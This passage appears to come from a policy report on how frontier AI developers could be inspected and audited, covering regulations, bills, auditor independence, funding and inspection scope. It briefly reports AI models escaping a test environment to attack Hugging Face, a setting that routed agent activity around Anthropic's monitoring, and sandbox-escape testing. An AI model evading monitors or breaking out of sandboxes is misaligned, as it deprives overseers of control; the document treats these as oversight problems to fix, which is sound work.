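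### Europe's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more direct power than any of these state laws. The European Commission's AI Office can require a developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can face the fines in the table, and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

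These powers do not allow a full inspection. The articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no right to enter a developer's offices. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission had no right to examine the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

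The Code of Practice explains one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it meets the act's requirements, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each new model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

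The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model. OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology before its release, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That does not prove a breach, because 20 days is a recommendation and OpenAI may have used other evaluators for longer. But a promise of "adequate" time evidently gives a company wide discretion over how long evaluators get.

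### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill from six House members, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo audits by accredited auditors, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* (September 2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists the six members, three Republicans and three Democrats.

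The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of inspection, and a company's size determines which apply. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would need a yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, to check whether it followed its own framework. The auditor would get access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary, but the company could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises.

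A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need continuous assessment by a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and practices are good enough, including for internal AI use. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not tone down a report before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to give the verifier a plan for fixing any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on it. The company would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

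Denying the verifier access could cost the company up to $1 million a day, compared with the $3 million that Illinois can impose for a repeat violation. The verifier would have to disclose any significant limits on its access and, if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days in most cases. The bill would also close a gap in SB 53 by requiring companies to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody got hurt.

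States would give up some authority in exchange. The bill would bar them from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that the sponsors narrowed this provision after criticism. Even so, the provision could override the Illinois audit, depending on how courts interpret "new". State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

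According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on July 23 and had not moved further by September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has been working on a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wants companies to work with government experts to test their models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By mid-October, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had joined the drafting, according to The News International's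 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill of its own, after Politico obtained a copy (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess developers and their models. As in the House bill, companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. But the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

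Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the override is consistent with that position only if the draft would be a strong law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

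Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that the draft would cancel most of the state laws while making it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model. He accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving officials wide discretion, given its fights with the Trump administration, and suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the override and let states set standards for evaluators.

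The important difference for inspection is how quickly an official could act on a bad finding. Under the House bill, a verifier's warning would go to an official who could act within days. Under Anthropic's draft, the official would first have to win a court case, which protects companies from political abuse but delays action against a dangerous model.

### Promises without penalties

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR reports that the document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

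The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

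The one real advantage of voluntary accords is speed. A company can invite an evaluator in next week, whereas Illinois gives companies until 2028. Some of these promises could also become enforceable. If a developer includes its White House pledge in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for breaking the pledge. Including the pledge is therefore a sign that a company is serious about it.

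### Whether to make inspection compulsory

The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse a voluntary inspection. A refusal can itself be informative, but only if outsiders notice it and can interpret it. Under those conditions, some economists would argue, customers will suspect the companies that refuse once the safest ones have all agreed, and soon only the worst will hold out. But a developer can cite trade secrets or a tight schedule, and because these reasons are sometimes true, outsiders may not be able to tell what a refusal means.

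Companies that agree to outside evaluation can still dictate the terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and argued for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. If evaluators had a legal right to a set testing period, such as 20 days, they would not have to accept a shorter one to get any access.

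A developer that hosts inspectors voluntarily also bears costs that a less careful competitor avoids. A law requiring every large developer to host them would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI said on September 9 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Companies also have self-interested reasons to want a federal law, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several and might replace stricter state laws.

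The most common objection is that compulsory audits turn into box-ticking. The Illinois audit is vulnerable to this because it mainly tests a company against its own framework, and developers already word some of their commitments loosely. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle to find a violation of either. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage vaguer promises.

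A narrow audit can still be useful. If a developer's framework commits staff to reviewing every serious alert, an auditor can check a sample of alerts to see whether they did. The House bill goes further by having licensed verifiers judge the framework itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to an independent crash test and argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for optional checks.

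However, a crash test has a measurable standard, while the House bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can yet measure either well. Two verifiers could look at the same evidence and disagree, and a company would prefer to hire the more lenient one. To discourage this, the bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved prove inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be thorough, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness.

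There may also be too few competent auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has lobbied for independent verification laws, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying the profession lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. The Chamber warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and breed distrust. Industry critics attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the House bill (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

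The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase audits in, but not to wait until enough auditors exist, because few people will build an auditing firm before anyone has to buy an audit. There are also few customers, since these laws cover only the largest developers. The House bill would give very large developers a year to hire a verifier, and that year would start only once Commerce has licensed a verifier with capacity to take on work. Congress would also receive a yearly report on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

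Rules that go out of date quickly are a harder problem. A yearly audit may describe models the company has already replaced. The House bill would require licensed verifiers to correct a report within seven days of deciding it no longer holds, and would let Commerce order an extra assessment after an incident. Both provisions would help, and Illinois could copy them.

Thresholds based on computing power will probably hold up less well over time. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so dangerous models could eventually require fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The House bill requires Commerce to review its thresholds every two years and take such advances into account, but only allows the department to raise them. The department would also need the power to lower the thresholds to keep covering dangerous models.

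## Choosing inspectors and keeping them independent

Internal auditors, a non-profit evaluator, a commercial auditor or a government institute could each inspect an AI developer. Those who know the company best are usually also the most dependent on it, and at present the company nearly always chooses who inspects it.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it lacks | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
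| Internal audit team | Potentially everything, all year round | Credibility with outsiders | The company's board |
| Non-profit evaluator, such as METR | What the company agrees to show, usually for a few days or weeks | Staff and legal powers | The company, by not inviting it back; donors, by withdrawing their money |
| Commercial auditor, such as Accenture | What the contract allows | Financial independence from the client, and often experience with frontier models | The company, by not renewing the contract |
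| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Mostly models, often before release | A view of the company's inner workings and, in Britain, a right of access | The government that funds it; the company can also refuse access |

Unlike the other outsiders, government institutes take no money from developers and can draw on their governments' security expertise. But they can still test only what the company allows. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute could not properly check whether the final safeguards worked. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the public had only OpenAI's word that it had fixed an earlier problem.

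### How internal audit works

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to the board, over the heads of the managers they examine. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have such a team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the standard procedure to AI developers. It has five steps:

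1. **Learn about the company.** The auditors read its strategy, board papers and safety framework to find out what it is trying to do and how much risk the board accepts.
2. **Rank the risks.** They score each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In an illustrative list, the theft of model weights by a foreign state scores 15, while misuse of an unreleased model by insiders scores 8.
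3. **Find the controls.** For each risk, they trace how it could lead to harm and mark each point where something should stop it. If the risk is that criminals use a model for a cyberattack, these points include the test that should detect the model's hacking ability, the filter that should block dangerous answers, and the decision to release the model.
4. **Plan the audits.** The chief audit executive, who heads the team, proposes which controls to examine, usually over the next 12 months, and the board approves the plan. The illustrative plan allows 100 days for auditing the hacking tests and 80 for incident response.
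5. **Audit and follow up.** The auditors check whether each control is well designed, then whether it works in practice. They report problems to managers and the board, with a person responsible for each repair, and later check that the repair happened. In one invented example, they discover that the company routinely deletes logs before anyone can use them to investigate an incident.

The second step largely determines what the auditors will look at. The illustrative list from December 2025 has five risks, none of which is a model breaking out of its test environment. The list was only a sample, but a real team could easily have left out the same risk before the summer of 2026. An outside inspector should therefore check the list of risks as well as the audits based on it.

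Audits are also difficult to time. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, whereas AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. They suggest yearly audits for decision-making procedures, which change slowly, and more frequent audits for model safeguards. After an unexpected event, a team can complete a quick review in six to eight weeks. Even that would have been too slow for OpenAI in July 2026 unless the company had kept its tests off until the review was over, because the main attack on Hugging Face came within days of the tests restarting.

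A company can staff the team with employees, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues consider it most flexible to have a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees. They also warn against letting engineers audit controls they recently helped to design.

Internal auditors can do some things better than outside inspectors. They are still at the company six months later to check whether it fixed a problem, and their old reports would show an outside inspector where to start looking. But they work for the company, and the board can keep their findings secret. Brundage and colleagues conclude that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. A developer could make its internal audit team more useful by letting outside inspectors read the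 team's reports and talk privately with the head of the team.

### When the company picks and pays

An auditor can become too lenient even without a bribe, because it may lose the client if its report is harsh, and other possible clients will notice. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor still wants next year's contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

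Inspectors have a stronger conflict of interest when they also sell other services to the same client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud when they appeared.

Evaluators disagree about whether to charge AI developers for their work. METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. CNBC reports that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. AVERI also audited Google DeepMind without pay and refuses money from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*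 (2025) argues instead that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally charges clients the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates.

Apollo has a point, because an industry worth trillions of dollars should not need charity to pay for its inspections. METR's policy makes its findings easier to trust for now, but METR is still not fully independent, because it needs companies to let it in and uses large amounts of free access to their models for its research. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. Donors can have preferences too, and one who gives because AI seems dangerous may be more pleased by an alarming report than a reassuring one.

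### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

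The new rules changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who got their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
- Independent engineers made "back-checks", in which they visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
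- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had picked a number that would pass instead of measuring.

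Duflo and colleagues found that the new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the false reports were due more to the incentives than to a few dishonest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because Gujarat's regulator saved its toughest penalties for extreme violations. Accurate reports might not have reduced pollution at all if the regulator had never punished anyone.

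The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the plants under the new rules got all of them together. Copying only the central payment may not produce the same result.

A factory inspector can measure the dust in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but an AI inspector often has to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. A lenient inspector can therefore reach a favourable conclusion without inventing any data. This makes the conflict of interest at least as worrying in AI as it was in Gujarat, and makes leniency much harder to detect.

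### Taking the choice and the payment away from the company

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models will act in line with human values. Anthropic chose the firm and is paying it directly, citing the urgency of the work. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat, though that does not mean Faculty will be lenient. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reports.

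Brundage and colleagues listed several possible sources of money for a pool: a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommended research into these options without choosing one, and wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

The amounts would be small for the developers. If six of them split a fund of $71 million, about what METR recently raised in commitments, each would pay about $12 million. The House bill would class a developer as "very large" if it spent $10 billion on AI over three years, and $12 million is roughly 0.1% of that.

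Insurers would have a strong reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe that would cost far more. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing it.

The industry could also run the pool itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision.

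Germany's TÜV inspection system is an encouraging precedent, but AI developers have less reason than its founders did to pay for strict inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system, which now covers everything from cars to medical devices. A brewer whose boiler explodes loses the brewery, but when OpenAI's models escaped, they broke into somebody else's servers. An inspection body that AI developers control could therefore become lenient towards all of them at once.

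Even with a pool, inspectors would still compete to please the companies if each company could pick its own inspector. The House bill has this weakness, because developers would hire their own licensed verifiers. A regulator or an independent body should choose instead. It could draw at random, but only from evaluators qualified for the particular job, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for example, knows about biological risks, and Apollo about deceptive models. A company could object to the choice if it had a good reason.

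### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and rotation

Many of the people best qualified to inspect an AI developer used to work for one and still own shares in it. Banning them all could leave too few inspectors, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company being audited, and everyone else on the audit must disclose theirs.

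METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its founder once described a policy that allowed some of these donations, though not from senior decision-makers, and kept them below half of METR's funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). METR now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

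Eight organisations, including METR and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a company. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not make a dependent evaluator more willing to criticise the company.

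A cooling-off period is a gap between working for a company and auditing it, or the reverse. An auditor who hopes for a job at Anthropic next year may not want to upset Anthropic now. A former employee may be too loyal to old colleagues or may hold a grudge. But a long gap would exclude the people whose knowledge is most up to date. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent employees a narrow technical task on an audit that somebody else leads.

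Rotating inspectors limits the familiarity that builds up between them and the developer over years of working together. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step down after five years. Under a similar rule for AI, a new lead inspector would need time to learn how the developer's systems work, but keeping some of the technical staff would preserve most of that knowledge. Replacing the whole inspection organisation every few years would be harder because there are so few to choose from.

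The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need other work. A pool would avoid the problem because no single company would pay the auditor.

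### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation helps outsiders tell competent auditors from poor ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in specialist fields such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. But outsiders can learn little about an auditor's incentives from a certificate or a place on California's planned register. Gujarat's regulator, for example, had already certified the auditors who were reporting false readings.

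Someone has to check the audits themselves. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. It could also pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. To keep it from being too friendly to either industry, they would fill a significant share of its board from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint members so that no single government controlled it.

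It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether they reach the same conclusion. This is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. It would be expensive, the company would have to give auditors access twice, and two honest auditors might disagree. Even so, repeating a small random sample of audits would give every auditor a reason to keep good records and avoid conclusions they could not defend.

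Auditors may also need protection from the companies they audit. A small non-profit could fear a lawsuit if its report lowered a developer's value. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting audits done in good faith and according to good practice, but limiting this protection so that victims of a disaster could still hold somebody responsible.

### How few inspectors there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. The leading developers employ thousands of people.

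| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time (October 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months to August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | About 15 to 20 (January 2026) | Charges clients the market rate |
| Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks | About 30, up from eight at the start of 2026 | $40 million from investors in August 2026 |
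| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (January 2026) | £66 million a year |

METR's funding is growing quickly. It announced the $71 million on August 14, 2026 (METR's *Updates*). In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, CNBC reports. That October, it welcomed a grant of about $17 million as a major step (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). The $71 million has been pledged, so METR may receive it over several years. Other non-profits are also growing. In October 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress but does not inspect companies (Epoch AI's *Funders*).

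Staff are harder to find than money. Between September 22 and November 5, 2026, METR published a test of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two parts of an Anthropic risk report, and the results of three weeks that it and Redwood Research spent attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. That is a lot for an organisation of its size, but a thorough inspection of even one developer would take much longer. The illustrative plan from Gomez and colleagues sets aside 280 days for three internal audits, while METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI.

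Small organisations also have to protect the secrets they see. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models, and had later searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably ask an inspector for proof of good security, though strict requirements would favour large firms like Accenture over small specialists.

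Hiring from the developers would be the quickest way to add inspectors, but it would bring in more people who own shares in their former employers or feel loyal to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Some of them will want jobs at AI companies later, so the cooling-off rules would have to cover them too.

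## Setting the scope, access and reporting terms of an inspection

Statutes set most of the terms for nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, but inspectors at an AI developer have to negotiate theirs. Even a company that welcomes inspectors can narrow the agreement so much that they have little chance of finding anything.

After the breaches of 2026, a developer might well claim that no model was used internally before its risk assessment was signed off. To test that claim, the developer and the inspectors would have to agree on what to examine, what the inspectors may see, when they visit, and who controls their findings.

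### One model, one set of promises, or the whole company

The narrowest inspection tests a single model, and its rigour depends largely on how much access the testers have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors might require white-box access. Testers also need time, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing the model would not settle the sample claim, however, because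 a model behaves the same whether or not somebody signed a form before using it.

In a third-party compliance review, outsiders check whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, in which reviewers judge whether the promises are good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

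Reviewers can grade a company directly against the text of its framework. This is cheap, but vague promises leave a lot of room for interpretation. Reviewers can also break each promise into specific controls, which either exist or don't, and test a random selection of them. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case and meeting to discuss it after each release. A third method is to score each process's maturity, from improvised to fully optimised, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

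The sample claim is easy to turn into a control. The system that gives staff access to models should reject any model without a recorded approval. But a company could pass this test even if a manager approved every risk assessment without reading it. The claim would be true but the assessments would be worthless, so an adequacy review would have to cover their quality.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, auditors may approve the flagship model while staff use a riskier research model, or someone may change a setting after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may behave differently with tools and a long task. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly. Auditors would therefore examine three things together: the models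 and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how people make decisions.

Charnock and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, recommend starting with three areas of internal AI use:

- **Monitoring of AI agents.** Inspectors would check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how much bad behaviour they miss, and whether anyone reviews the alerts in time. High coverage can hide an important gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face attack.
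- **Restrictions on agents.** Inspectors would try to get an agent out of its sandbox, or to obtain passwords and computing power that its task does not require. Anthropic has reported that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes.
- **Alignment**, which here means whether models behave as their developers intend. Inspectors would test versions saved during training as well as the finished model, because a warning sign can appear during training and later disappear from view.

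The paper describes these areas as a minimum and lists governance among the later additions, so a company could undergo the recommended inspection without anyone checking the sample claim. If a developer wants credit for following its own approval procedure, the agreement should put that procedure in scope.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The parties also have to decide how much the inspectors will accept without checking. The AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues make this choice explicit. The costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

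| Level | Length | What the auditors take on trust | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas they sample are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
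| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring equipment works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware, or several parties working together | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the inspectors would test the sample claim mainly by reading the company's list of approvals and interviewing a few key people. At AAL-2, they would compare the approvals with direct evidence, such as usage logs, and interview staff in several departments. That is enough to confirm that the company followed its procedure for the models they examined, but not to confirm the words "no model", because the company could have left one off the list.

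Auditors could close that gap only at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why those levels are not yet achievable.

Auditors would first have to know that they are seeing everything. This is hard because an employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick. One partial solution is compute accounting, in which auditors add up the company's computing power and subtract what its declared projects used. A large unexplained remainder could indicate a secret training run. Rewarding employees who reveal hidden projects could also help.

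Secrecy is another obstacle, because the best evidence often contains the company's most valuable information. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could in principle let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing anything else, but it still needs too much computing power to be practical at this scale. A conclusion at AAL-3 or AAL-4 also has to stay true after the auditors reach it, which requires equipment that detects important changes and that the company cannot secretly alter.

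In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. In the meantime, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Systems, staff and documents

Inspectors who can use a company's systems directly can see how its safeguards work in practice. METR, for example, found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around Anthropic's monitoring, a flaw that would have been hard to spot from a written description. But attacking live systems can set off false alarms or interrupt real work, so the company may need to label the inspectors' traffic.

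Staff know things nobody has written down, including where the real procedure differs from the official one. Inspectors can interview them, send them questionnaires, watch demonstrations, sit in on meetings and read internal chat channels. Some employees will hold back. They may fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, want to protect a valuable job, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews that employees can trust to be anonymous. They also suggest that managers explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover. The company could more simply state in writing that no such agreement applies to conversations with the inspectors.

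Inspectors can use incident logs, agent transcripts and board minutes to check a company's claims and to decide which systems to test and whom to interview. The documents that companies share most readily are often the least useful. An organisation chart, for instance, shows who should approve a model but not whether staff waited for that approval.

The employee-level access that Charnock and colleagues recommend is much broader than developers have usually had in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That rule can work when an outsider repeats one of the company's own tests, because both sides know in advance what the test requires. It works badly for an open-ended investigation, because the inspectors cannot know which records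 they need until they have seen some of them, and the company would decide what counts as necessary.

An agreement can instead grant requests by default and attach a consequence to refusals. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing under which auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, meaning they count the missing evidence against the company. If the developer refused without good reason to show the usage logs for one model, the inspectors would not assume that the logs were clean. Because some refusals will be justified, a neutral arbitrator should be available to settle disputes quickly, before they use up a short visit.

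### How long to stay and when to come

A fixed-length visit is the easiest to plan, but it ends on schedule even if the inspectors have just found something. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six only because the company agreed. A flexible visit lasts until the inspectors have answered an agreed set of questions. The two sides need a stopping rule and probably a maximum length to keep it from running too long.

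Charnock and colleagues prefer to have inspectors present continuously, because a developer's internal systems change so fast that findings from a short visit go out of date. Inspectors who stay can also follow a problem until the company fixes it and then test the fix. Where there are too few inspectors, Charnock and colleagues would accept repeated flexible visits for now, with extra ones after serious incidents.

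If the company chooses when to invite inspectors, it may wait until it expects a good result. A regular schedule prevents this but gives staff time to tidy up beforehand. A visit triggered by an event, such as a jump in a model's abilities or the failure of a safeguard, brings inspectors in when the risk is highest, but often only the company knows the event has happened. This would be a serious weakness in testing the sample claim, because a company that forgets to assess a new model before using it could also forget to tell inspectors that the model exists.

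Unannounced visits show how people work on an ordinary day. If a company requires vetting, an escort and a company laptop for inspectors, it could arrange these in advance and leave only the date open. Surprise adds little for evidence that is hard to alter, such as a server log that staff cannot edit. It is more useful for interviews, because managers have less time to coach staff.

Brundage and colleagues propose inspecting governance once or twice a year and technical decisions after each major release or incident, with automatic checks for settings that can change at any moment. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse when those conditions changed.

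A continuous presence does not by itself raise an inspection to AAL-3, because an inspector with an employee's account can miss a secret project that most employees don't know about.

### Trade secrets and court orders

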